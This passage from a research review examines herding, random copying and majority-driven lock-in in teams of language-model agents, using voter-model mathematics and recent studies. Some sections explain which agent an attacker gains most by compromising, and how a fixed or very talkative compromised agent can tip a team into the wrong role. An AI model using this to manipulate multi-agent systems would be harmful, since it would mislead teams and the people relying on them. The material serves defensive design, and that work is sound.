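Under strong influence, herding weakened when each agent could choose 12 songs instead of four. Average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for every model. Unpredictability in the influence worlds fell less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201. It fell by a larger proportion in the independent worlds, so the influence worlds went from 8.6 to 13 times as unpredictable as the independent ones.

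Which four songs an agent opens matters because it can't recommend the others. Popularity therefore affects both which songs agents consider and how they judge them. A list of jobs with a count of agents beside each could have the same effect if agents read the details of only the most popular jobs. Making the agents less random doesn't solve the problem, since the eight models that didn't reason diverged slightly further, on average, at a lower randomness setting.

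The human comparison is only a rough guide. People heard songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also chose how many songs to try, and they strongly favored songs near the top of a list, while most models did not. The agents had no correct answer, no reward for accuracy or for conforming, and no way to talk to each other. Every world used copies of a single model. Hashemi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the whole difference to whether the participants were people or AI.

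Showing agents the counts may also have encouraged herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier herding experiment but replaced the stated counts with a round-table discussion, from which agents had to infer what the others thought. Herding fell sharply and in some setups disappeared. So a dashboard showing how many agents hold each job may be riskier than letting agents discuss the work.

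### Do more capable models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general intelligence index herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where −1 would mean that a higher-scoring model always diverged less than a lower-scoring one. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

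*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, reached the opposite conclusion. In it, four agents acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate decided in turn whether to approve a loan. Each agent read the application and the full answers of those before it, including their reasons and stated confidence, and the last agent's decision was final. The researchers ran 5,760 invented applications through different orders of the four roles.

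With a small Llama model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models more than 20 times larger, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models lock in to the first agent's decision.

High agreement could come from correlated choice as well as from copying, but the effect of changing the order suggests that the larger models did copy. With the large Llama model, the approval rate was lowest (71.5%) when the risk manager went first and highest (93.2%) when the data scientist did. If the agents almost always agreed, the risk manager approved about 72% of applications when it went first and about 93% when it followed the data scientist, so it must have changed its decision on at least a fifth of them.

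The same results weaken the claim that order matters more in larger models. The gap between the highest and lowest approval rates was 59 percentage points for the small model and about 21 for each of the two large ones. The paper's main text also gives smaller gaps for some of the same models, so the exact sizes are uncertain. In the large models, agents in different roles seem to have started with more similar views, but later agents almost never departed from the first decision.

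The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite conclusions:

| | Hashemi and colleagues | Bajaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Counts of recommendations | Earlier decisions with full reasons |
| Length of the sequence | 720 agents | 4 agents |
| Choice | Up to 4 of 48 songs | Approve or deny |
| Models compared | 13, including 5 reasoning models | 3 with reported results, none of them reasoning models |
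| Main evidence | Distance from independent choices | Agreement, corrections and effect of order |

A count of other agents' choices contains no argument, so a capable model may find it easier to set aside than a well-written explanation from another agent. The loan study compared models mainly by size, and its large models date from 2024. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Other experiments suggest that capability helps an agent resist herding mostly when it lets the agent solve the problem by itself. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), larger models solved more tasks and tended to resist a unanimous wrong majority on the ones they could solve. The same model could almost never conform on a task it could do but conform more than 60% of the time on one it couldn't. Model size alone did not significantly predict conformity.

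When the right choice is a matter of social judgment, more capable models may be no better at resisting conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested models in social, workplace and educational scenarios. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, conformed least, at 64%, while one of the strongest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, conformed 79% of the time. An agent choosing a job can check whether any functions still lack tests, but it often has to judge whether the team would gain more from another reviewer or another builder.

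In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every frontier model tested conformed, but mainly to wrong answers close to its own. A builder might therefore follow a neighbor into fixing code, and later into testing it, more readily than it would switch straight to testing. In the same study, ten other participants often had no more influence than five.

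*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that telling a model to trust itself makes it reject its peers whether they are right or wrong. Having the model reason through the question first can work better, because it gives the model something to check its peers' answers against. In the job example, this is like getting a better clue. Wrong herds become less common, but a bad first agent can still mislead the team if the others assume its clue was as good as theirs.

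## Random copying and the chance that one error takes over

The agents in the herding model weigh evidence before they follow anyone. Under random copying, an agent instead takes the job of a randomly chosen neighbor. Few language-model agents are likely to behave exactly like this, but the rule is simple enough that we can calculate the exact chance that one error takes over a team, so it is a useful baseline for more realistic rules.

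### The voter model and the invasion process

In each update of the **voter model**, a randomly picked agent adopts a random neighbor's role (random pull copying). In the **invasion process**, the agent instead gives its own role to a random neighbor (random push copying).

In a team of 12, a round is twelve of these updates, so each agent gets one turn per round on average. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) point out in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* that any finite network eventually reaches a state where every agent has the same role, after which no role can change. This assumes two-way links and a path between any two agents.

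To find which role takes over, Sood and colleagues look for a quantity that stays the same on average. Under pull copying, this is the total number of links that agents in role B have. Suppose there are N agents, and agent i, in role A with k<sub>i</sub> links, is linked to agent j, in role B with k<sub>j</sub> links.

- Agent i gets the turn with probability 1/N and looks at j with probability 1/k<sub>i</sub>. It then joins B and brings k<sub>i</sub> links, so B's average gain is 1/N × 1/k<sub>i</sub> × k<sub>i</sub> = 1/N.
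- Agent j gets the turn with probability 1/N and looks at i with probability 1/k<sub>j</sub>. It then leaves B and takes k<sub>j</sub> links with it, so B's average loss is also 1/N.

The gain and the loss cancel on every link between the two roles, so B's total doesn't change on average. But the process ends with B holding either all the links or none. The takeover probability therefore has to equal B's share at the start:

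P(B takes over) = (sum of the degrees of agents in B) / (sum of the degrees of all agents)

Under push copying, the same argument works if each agent is weighted by 1 divided by its degree. Agent j recruits i with probability 1/N × 1/k<sub>j</sub>, which adds 1/k<sub>i</sub> to B's total, and i recruits j with probability 1/N × 1/k<sub>i</sub>, which removes 1/k<sub>j</sub>. The average gain and average loss are both 1/(N × k<sub>i</sub> × k<sub>j</sub>), so they cancel.

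An agent with more links is therefore more likely to spread its role under pull copying and less likely to under push copying. Antal, Redner and Sood explain why in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*. Under pull copying, other agents will probably copy a well-connected agent before it copies one of them. Under push copying, one of the well-connected agent's many neighbors will probably recruit it before it recruits anyone.

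### One error in a team of 12

In a ring or a complete network, every agent has the same number of links, so a role's takeover probability equals its share of the agents. In the two-role version of the team, a single seed in role B takes over with probability 1/12, or about 8%.

In the three-job version, copying eventually puts all 12 agents in the same job, even without an initial error. If the group starts with 4 builders, 4 testers and 4 reviewers, each job has a 4/12 chance of taking over. If a builder switches to testing by mistake, testing's chance rises to 5/12 and building's falls to 3/12. The mistake changes each of these chances by only 1/12, so most of the harm comes from the copying itself.

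Random copying also doesn't enlarge the error on average. In the two-role team, a 1/12 chance of 12 wrong agents still averages out to one wrong agent. Single runs vary a lot, though. Each time the number of agents in B changes, it is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so the chance that it ever reaches m is 1/m. The error therefore spreads to at least one other agent in half of all runs and to half the team in a sixth of them.

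In a complete network, a takeover takes an average of (N − 1)² updates, according to Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2018) in *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations*. For 12 agents, that is 121 updates, or about ten rounds. Errors that die out last about two rounds on average. A team that finishes its work in five rounds would therefore rarely see a complete takeover, though it could still lose a job it needed.

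### A seed at the center of a star

In the star of 12, the hub has 11 links and each outer agent has one, for a total of 22. Under pull copying, a seed at the hub takes over with probability 11/22 and a seed at an outer position with probability 1/22. Under push copying, the hub counts for 1/11 and each outer agent for 1, so the total is 11 + 1/11.

| Where the seed starts | Pull copying | Push copying |
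|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/122 ≈ 0.008 |
| One outer agent | 1/22 ≈ 0.045 | 11/122 ≈ 0.09 |
| Average over all 12 positions | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |

An error that starts in a random agent is no more likely to take over the star than the ring. But an attacker can choose which agent to compromise. If agents choose jobs by looking at others, compromising the hub is 11 times as effective as compromising an outer agent. If they recruit one another instead, the ratio is reversed. A designer therefore has to know which way agents copy before deciding which one to guard.

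### When the wrong job looks slightly better

So far, agents have had no preference between roles. Suppose B looks a little better, perhaps because testers report more successes than builders do. In a ring or a complete network, suppose also that whenever the number of agents in B changes, it is r times as likely to rise as to fall. One seed then takes over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r<sup>N</sup>)

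With r = 1.1, a 10% advantage for B, a single seed in B takes over a team of 12 with probability 13%, compared with 8% when agents have no preference. In a team of 120, the 10% advantage raises the probability from 0.8% to 9%. The preference multiplies the risk by 1.6 in the small team and by 11 in the large one, because chance plays a smaller part in a large team. For the same reason, a slight preference for the right role protects a large team more. If A has the 10% advantage, a seed in B takes over the small team about 5% of the time and the large one about once in a million.

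In a star, the takeover probability depends on the direction of copying. Under pull copying, if agents in A reconsider their role 10% more often than agents in B, B takes over the star of 12 with a probability of about 9%, averaged over the seed's position. Under push copying, if agents in B recruit 10% more often than agents in A, that average is about 17%. Tkadlec and colleagues report that in a very large star with push copying, a 10% advantage has the same effect on takeover probability as a 21% advantage in a complete network, but takeovers take much longer in the star.

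### One-way networks

If links run only one way, one agent can determine the role that every agent ends up with. Suppose the 12 agents form a chain in which each one sees only the agent before it. The first agent, called the source, sees nobody and so never changes its role, which spreads down the chain until every agent has it. A misassigned agent elsewhere can pass its error to the agents after it for a while, but the source's role eventually replaces the error.

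An error therefore takes over with probability 1 if it starts at the source and 0 if it starts at any of the other 11 positions, so the average is again 1/12. Making B look slightly better doesn't change these probabilities, because only the source's role can last. A team has the same weakness if everyone reads the lead agent's work but the lead agent reads nobody's.

With two sources, a role may neither take over nor die out. *Natural Models for Evolution on Networks* (Mertzios, Nikoletseas and colleagues, 2011) mentions this case in describing earlier work by Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak. If the sources hold different roles, an agent that sees both keeps switching between them.

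### Agents that never change jobs

Now suppose the seed is a fixed agent, perhaps a compromised one. It never copies anyone, but others can copy it. Its role eventually takes over any finite connected network with two-way links, provided no other agent is fixed in a different role.

This happens because, under pull copying, an agent gets its role from a neighbor, which had copied one of its own neighbors, and so on. This trail moves randomly through the network as it goes back in time, and in a finite network it eventually reaches the fixed agent.

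Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003) gives an early version of this result. The "zealot" returns to its favorite opinion by itself, but it is not quite a fixed agent because its neighbors can sway it. It eventually wins over everyone on an infinite line or flat grid, but on an infinite three-dimensional grid its influence fades with distance because some trails never reach it.

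A fixed agent can take a long time to convert the whole team. According to *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012), the time that a zealot's opinion needs to spread along a line grows with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team quadruples the time. In a complete network of 12, one fixed agent needs about 17 rounds on average to convert the other 11, but many of them move to B well before then. The average number of agents in B, including the fixed one, is 2 after one round, 5 after five rounds and 7.6 after ten. With a misassigned agent instead of a fixed one, the average stays at 1.

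A designer can counter a compromised agent with **anchors**, agents fixed in the right role. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, studied agents that never change roles. When both roles have fixed agents, neither role can take over. In a complete network, the free agents divide on average in the same ratio as the fixed ones. With one compromised agent in B and one anchor in A, half the free agents are in B on average, and with three anchors, a quarter are.

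When there are few fixed agents, the share of free agents in B can swing far from its average. With one fixed agent on each side, every count from zero to ten of the ten free agents in B is equally likely. The swings shrink as the number of fixed agents grows, whatever the size of the team, so a few dozen fixed agents could keep a team of thousands near the average.

Anchors are less useful for keeping a mix of jobs. Suppose one agent is fixed in each of the three jobs, and the other nine copy at random in a complete network. No job can disappear, and each has four agents on average. But the nine agents can divide among the three jobs in 55 ways, all equally likely here, and only one gives four agents in each job, so the team has the right mix less than 2% of the time. Two anchors in each job raise this to about 6%, and three raise it to 16% but leave only three agents free to choose.

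The anchors' positions also matter. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) notes that Yildiz and colleagues studied the best positions for fixed agents in the voter model in 2013. In the star, suppose one outer agent is compromised and everyone else starts in A. Under pull copying, an anchor at the hub protects the whole team, because the other outer agents see only the hub. If the anchor is at another outer position, half the free agents end up in B on average. If the compromised agent is the hub, an outer anchor protects only itself.

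### Kirman's ants

Free agents may also sometimes choose without copying anyone. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, used this idea to explain why most ants, given two identical food sources, crowded around one for a while and then moved to the other. In Kirman's model, ants recruit each other at random, but each ant also has a small chance of switching by itself.

Whether the ants herd depends on the balance between recruitment and independent switching. If independent switching is rare enough, nearly all the ants are at one source most of the time, but if it is more common, they usually divide about evenly (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020, *Schrödinger's ants*). They never settle permanently in either case because they never stop switching.

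Suppose each agent in a team usually copies a random teammate but sometimes picks one of two roles by tossing a coin. If every agent can copy every other, the team tends to herd into one role when the probability of a coin toss is below 2/(N + 1), and to split evenly when it is above. This threshold is about 15% for a team of 12 but less than 2% for a team of 120. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) also finds that larger groups need less independent switching to prevent herding, and that how much they need depends on the network.

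Independent choice also limits how long a herd lasts. Moran and colleagues found that the typical time for ants to move from one source to the other depends only on how often they switch independently, not on how strongly they recruit. If agents toss a coin on 5% of their turns, a herd in the wrong role typically lasts around 20 rounds.

Suppose that agents who choose independently check the task instead of tossing a coin, and are right 90% of the time. In the long run, an average of 10% of the agents will be in the wrong role, however often they check. If they rarely check and mostly copy, the whole team is usually right but sometimes almost entirely wrong. If they check often, one or two of the 12 agents are usually wrong. Copying therefore mainly affects whether the errors happen all at once.

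Checking has to be frequent to contain a compromised agent. Suppose one agent in a complete network of 12 is fixed in B, and the others choose correctly every time they check. If they check on a tenth of their turns, an average of 45% of them will still be in B. Checking on a fifth of their turns reduces this to 27%, and checking on half reduces it to 8%.

### Do language models copy at random?

The best support for random copying comes from agents outside a laboratory. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied AI agents that discovered, while taking a timed test, that they could edit a small public wiki. The study compared the text posted under each of 1,201 usernames with what was visible at the time.

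The agents chose each option roughly in proportion to how often they saw it. A page that accounted for a fifth of the recent edits received about a fifth of the choices. To test wording, the researchers examined 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. They plotted the chance that an agent used a form against that form's share of the examples on the page. The slope was between 0.79 and 0.94, depending on the kind of wording, where 1 would mean exact proportion. Choosing an option in proportion to its visible share gives the same probabilities as copying one visible example at random.

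The agents also had habits of their own, and sometimes wrote one form when only the other was visible. This works much like independent switching in Kirman's model. De Marzo and colleagues found that independent choice accounted for about 9% of uses for terms invented on the wiki, 23% for near-synonyms and 28% for habits such as capitalization. If 12 agents copied jobs this way and had no preference between the jobs, a rate of 9% would be low enough for herding, but 23% and 28% would be too high.

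Jobs may differ from words, though. An agent loses nothing by copying a word, and the wiki agents benefited from being understood, whereas a team can do worse if it has too many testers. De Marzo and colleagues also knew only what the agents could have read, not what they did read.

Laboratory experiments give less support. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly name an object, with each agent hearing one other agent's choice at a time. When the labels were meaningless, any of them could become the shared choice, as expected under random copying. The time to agreement also grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, as it does for a takeover in the voter model.

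The agents favored one label when the labels were real words. When eight GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 agents, "Cat" won consistently. This matches the voter model, in which a slight preference matters more as the team grows. If agents have even a weak preference for one job, a large team whose members copy each other will probably all end up doing it, whichever agents started there.

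Models also differ in how easily others sway them. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed equal numbers of large, medium and small models from the same family and started each size with its own meaningless label. Under random copying, each label would win a third of the time. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. In tests with only two models, the stronger one's label won between 67% and 83% of the time, rather than the expected 50%.

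Minegishi and colleagues trace this to how models use their memory of earlier labels. A random copier would repeat each label as often as it appeared in its memory. The three open-weight model families they analyzed repeated the most common label more often than that, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. An error might therefore be more likely to spread in a mixed team if it starts with the strongest models, even when every agent has the same number of links.

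Agents may also give extra weight to the position they already hold. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) found that which side of a claim agents took depended on the messages they received, their current side and a built-in lean that remained even without messages. In the voter model, by contrast, an agent's current role has no effect on the role it chooses when it gets a turn.

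None of these experiments measured how agents copy jobs, and agents probably have stronger preferences between jobs than between invented words. The customer agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested may have drifted toward a familiar service role, and Dochkina's sequential agents looked for gaps to fill, whereas a random copier would do neither.

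## Majority-following, tipping points and lock-in

Majority-following resists a single error better than random copying does, but it can keep a team in the wrong role once most of its agents have adopted that role.

### A curve for conformity and bias

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing options, most of them political positions. Each simulation used 50 agents, all copies of one model, and each agent supported one of the two options. One agent at a time received a list of the other 49 agents' options, under random names and in random order, and replied with the option it wanted to support. The agents had no task, no memory and no reward for agreeing, and the prompt didn't include the agent's own current option.

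For almost every model and pair, an agent's choices followed the same S-shaped curve:

P = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)]

In the two-role team, P is the chance that an agent chooses role A. The majority's lean, m, is the share of visible agents in A minus the share in B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The agent's own bias, h, is positive if the agent favors A. The conformity strength, β, sets how steep the curve is. The function tanh is a standard one that rises from −1 to 1.

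With β = 2 and no bias, an agent chooses A 50% of the time when the others are evenly split, 88% when three quarters of them are in A, and 98% when all of them are. A bias of h = 0.2 has the same effect as adding 0.2 to A's lead, so the agent chooses A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split.

### The condition for lock-in

Physicists use the same curve to describe magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another and with an outside magnetic field. De Marzo and colleagues apply a result from that work to find when a group can get stuck on the option it doesn't favor.

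Suppose a large team has a lean of m. Agents that update choose A with probability P, which pushes the lean toward 2P − 1, or tanh β(m + h). The team stays where it is only if the two are equal:

m = tanh β(m + h)

Suppose the agents favor A, so h is positive, but nearly all of them are in B. If h is small, the equation has a stable solution with m well below zero, and the team can stay there. As h grows, the right-hand side rises until this solution disappears. At that point, the two sides are equal and have the same slope in m. The left side has slope 1 and the right side has slope β(1 − m²), so m² = 1 − 1/β.

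With β = 2, this gives m = −0.71, which means that about 85% of the agents are in B. For tanh β(m + h) to equal −0.71, β(m + h) has to be −0.88. Then m + h is −0.44, and h is 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27. A team with a smaller bias than this can lock in to the wrong role, and a team with a larger one always returns to A. For any β above 1, the critical bias is

h<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

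where artanh reverses tanh. It is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3. At β = 1 or below, lock-in can't happen.

An agent with a bias of 0.27 chooses A 74% of the time from an even split, so agents can prefer the right role almost three to one and still be on the edge of lock-in. With a bias of 0.2, a large team can stay in a state where 94% of its agents are in B. The team drifts to that state if more than about 71% of its agents start in B, and back to A if fewer do.

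In a small team, lock-in is temporary because enough agents eventually happen to choose A in quick succession. Suppose 12 agents all start in B and all see one another, with β = 2. Most of them hold A after an average of 28 rounds if they have a bias of 0.2 toward A, and after about 670 if they have no bias.

### Groups that started in the wrong state

Lock-in was possible for more than 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini model and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Larger models usually had a higher β than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families. Hashemi and colleagues, by contrast, found weaker herding in more capable models. The results may differ because De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that offered it.

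To test the theory, the researchers took 20 random pairs of options for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with about 95% of the agents on the option they didn't favor. The groups stayed with that option where the calculation allowed lock-in and recovered where it didn't. The critical bias separated the two kinds of pair well.

The option a group settled on could depend on how many agents started with it. When groups of Gemma agents began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on the first. When 70% of the agents began with the second, some groups settled on each. When 90% did, nearly every group stayed with the second. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", because the model's bias was too strong for a starting majority to overcome. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, returned to its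 preferred option even on the gender pair.

In these tests, the "wrong" state is only the one that a group would not have reached from an even start. An agent choosing a job may also see untested code or an idle teammate, which could give it a reason to leave a crowded job. No agent in these tests had such a reason.

### Hysteresis and fixed agents

Lock-in makes a group's current choice depend on its history, even when its agents have no memory. This is called hysteresis. Two groups of identical agents in identical conditions can hold opposite options because different agents influenced them earlier.

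De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated lock-in by adding agents whose choice was fixed to a group of 50 regular agents. They began with 30 fixed agents for one option, reduced the number step by step to zero, built up to 30 for the other option, and then reversed the sequence. The regular agents kept their majority well past the point where the fixed agents began to oppose it, then switched abruptly. In the reversed sequence, they switched at a different point.

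In another trial, the researchers added 35 fixed agents supporting "biological sex classification" and later withdrew them. The 50 regular agents switched to that option and kept it after the fixed agents left. With the energy options, the group returned to renewables even after as many as 225 fixed agents had been added and withdrawn.

The 35 agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, so this trial is evidence against one agent tipping a group in which everyone sees everyone. But 35 was not the minimum, since the sweeps flipped the same pair with no more than 30. The minimum can be calculated from the same curve by including the fixed agents in the lean that regular agents see, then finding how many it takes for the old majority state to disappear. For 50 regular agents with β = 2, all starting in A, the tipping points are:

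| Regular agents' bias | Fixed agents in B needed to tip 50 regular ones |
|---|---|
| 0.2 toward A | About 20 |
| None | About 10 |
| 0.2 toward B | About 2 |

Across the models and pairs tested, the observed tipping points closely matched the calculated ones on average. The researchers report that in some cases fewer than 10% of agents were enough to tip the group. With β = 2, the threshold can be that low only if agents already lean toward the new option.

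Agents respond to the share they see, which may differ from the actual share. If teammates judge popularity by counting messages, one compromised tester that posts far more than anyone else can have the influence of several agents.

In a small team, one fixed agent can also tip the majority by luck. Suppose the 12 agents all see one another, with β = 2 and no bias, and one is fixed in B. The calculated tipping point is about two fixed agents, but the other 11 occasionally choose B by chance. It takes an average of 46 rounds for 7 of the 12 to be in B, compared with about 670 without the fixed agent. A team that finishes its work in ten rounds would usually avoid this, but one that runs for days might not.

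An agent that is only misassigned is much less dangerous, because on its first turn it sees 11 others in A and has a 98% chance of joining them.

### Committed minorities among language-model agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) measured tipping points in a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same name. The populations had 24 or 48 agents, each of which remembered its last few meetings. At the start, every agent's memory was filled with the same name. The researchers then introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other name.

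The share of fixed agents needed to overturn a name ranged from 2% of the population with Llama 3 70B to 67% with the older Llama 2 70B. The Llama 3 population had 48 members, so 2% is one agent. A single fixed agent can therefore tip a whole population, at least when it promotes the name that the population would have preferred anyway. With Llama 3.1 70B, the population abandoned its weaker name without any fixed agents.

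These preferences don't always show up when an agent is tested alone. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose each of two names about half the time. By their third meeting, they favored one name, because they reacted differently to mixed experiences depending on which name had come last. A designer who finds that a lone agent is neutral between building and testing can't assume that a team of such agents will be.

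The share of committed agents needed to tip a population can depend heavily on the direction of the change. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed 3% of DeepSeek agents moved the population from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the two figures were 21% and 29%. These thresholds are for large populations. In small ones, the number needed can vary considerably from run to run.

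In both studies, any agent could interact with any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead placed agents on networks of 10,000 agents each. To avoid millions of queries, they used lookup tables of how likely each of four models was to choose each name, given every possible memory. The table below gives the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn a name.

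| Model | Preferred name, everyone linked | Preferred name, four links each | Other name, everyone linked | Other name, four links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Three of the four models were easier to tip when each agent had only four possible partners, though the difference was negligible for QwQ's preferred names. Llama was harder to tip from its preferred names. The placement of the committed agents made a larger difference than the number of links. On a network with a few large hubs, the median was 3% when the committed agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were in the positions with the fewest links.

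Naming games reward players for making the same choice, so these thresholds probably apply better to a team changing its shared file format than to one changing its mix of roles.

### One deviant among eleven or among three

An agent in a network may see only a few teammates, so a single deviant can be a large part of what it sees. Suppose everyone is in A, with β = 2 and no bias. Each agent then chooses B on 1.8% of its turns. If an agent sees 11 others and one of them moves to B, the lean falls from 1 to 9/11 and the agent's chance of choosing B rises to 3.7%. If it sees only three others, one deviant lowers the lean to 1/3 and raises the chance to 21%.

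The deviant does more harm in the second case, even though fewer agents see it. If it is fixed in B, it adds about 0.2 switches to B in the first round when 11 agents see it (11 × 1.9%) and about 0.6 when three do (3 × 19%). Small views also help a team recover, for the same reason. If one agent returns to A while everyone else is in B, each neighbor that sees three agents has a 21% chance of following it.

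This comparison assumes that β is the same whether an agent sees three others or 11. If β were 4 in the smaller view, one deviant in three would raise the chance of switching only to 6.5%. The measurements disagree about how β changes with group size:

- De Marzo and colleagues found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly between groups of 20 and groups of 500, while the bias tended to shrink.
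- An earlier study of mostly older models, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, began with groups of ten and found that β was usually larger in smaller groups. Its options were meaningless letters.
- Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, refitted β for six models. It fell with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, stayed near 1.9 for DeepSeek, and showed no decline for two reasoning models.

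Itkin also found a likely cause of the decline. GPT-4o's β stopped falling when the prompt stated how many agents held each opinion, so the model had apparently been miscounting long lists. Three neighbors are easy to count, which suggests that β is at least as high in a small view as in a large one. However, Itkin warns that this method overestimates β in small groups.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested an agent that sees only three others, which the previous three studies did not. They told a small model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had supported a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of supporters.

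When one of three accounts had supported the post, the model shared it between 2% and 82% of the time, depending on the post. When two of ten had, it shared no post more than 1% of the time. This supports the idea that a lone deviant has more influence when an agent sees fewer neighbors, at least for three of the four posts. The model shared the fourth only 2% of the time even when it saw just three accounts.

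But the curve with a fixed β and h can't describe these results. The model shared the posts at most 1% of the time with two supporters out of ten, but between 20% and 94% of the time with 20 out of 100, even though the proportion was the same. When Baumann and Starnini applied the response they had measured with 155 accounts to networks where most agents had only a few, they greatly overestimated how easily posts would spread. The 21% in the example is therefore an illustration, and predicting how a real team behaves requires measuring its agents with the number of neighbors they will have.

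Sharing a post also differs from changing jobs. An agent in role A is an example of A for its neighbors to copy, but an agent that hasn't shared a post isn't supporting a rival one. Agents also could not take back a post once they had shared it.

*Physics of Agents* (2026) gives some support for a local version of the curve. It models agents that respond only to their neighbors. After being fitted to random networks, the model could also predict behavior on kinds of network that were not used to fit it. On questions with a right answer, agents that held that answer had more influence than agents that didn't. An error in a job that teammates can check may therefore spread less than the curve suggests.

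In small groups, a larger majority also does not always produce more conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), an agent answered questions after hearing from six others. When the number giving the same answer fell from six to three, Llama 3 70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, as expected if agents follow the majority. But Qwen2 72B conformed more when one of the six disagreed with the rest (39.9%) than when all six agreed (30.0%). *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes similar contradictions in other studies. A few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but a single correct peer increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions.

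Letting agents see more of their teammates protects the team from errors only if most of the team is right. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents in a highly connected network began with a four-to-three split and low confidence. By the third round, they had confidently agreed on the wrong answer.

### Do firm role instructions act like a bias?

If a firm instruction such as "You are a builder; keep building" works like a larger h, it should protect a team well. With β = 2, a bias of h = 0.5 toward A reduces the chance of switching from 21% to 3.4% for an agent that sees three others, one of them in B. It also rules out lock-in, because 0.5 is above the critical value of 0.27.

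An instruction could instead make the agent pay less attention to everyone, which would lower β and make the result worse. With β = 1 and no bias, the same agent switches 34% of the time, and 12% of the time even when all its neighbors are in A. The instruction could also make the agent almost never switch, which is useful if it has the right job but harmful otherwise.

No study in this area has measured which of these happens. The biases that De Marzo and colleagues measured came from the models' training and the names of the options. When they changed the prompt's introduction, the curve kept its shape but β and h shifted, sometimes enough to determine whether lock-in was possible. Baumann and Starnini found that wording can matter a great deal when an agent sees only a few accounts. With one supporter among three accounts, Mistral shared "Migration must be limited" 20% of the time and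 "Migration must be stopped" 2% of the time. The difference between posts was much smaller with many accounts. De Marzo and colleagues also found that the bias tended to shrink in larger groups, so role instructions may work best for agents that see only a few others.

Firmer language may add little, though. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* varied the authority behind a social norm from a casual remark by a few people to an order from executives. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88%, and authority had no consistent effect. The experiment strengthened the pressure to conform, not the agent's own instructions, but it suggests that models don't reliably respond more strongly to stronger wording. Shekkizhar and colleagues' most explicit role prompt also did not stop Gemini-2.5-Flash from echoing its partner.

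A direct test would need only one agent. Researchers could tell it that it is a builder, in neutral, mild or firm terms, and show it every possible split between building and testing among three neighbors, then among 11. They would have to repeat each question many times to estimate how likely each answer is. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* uses this kind of repetition to compare a model's answers to the same question before and after it sees a false consensus.

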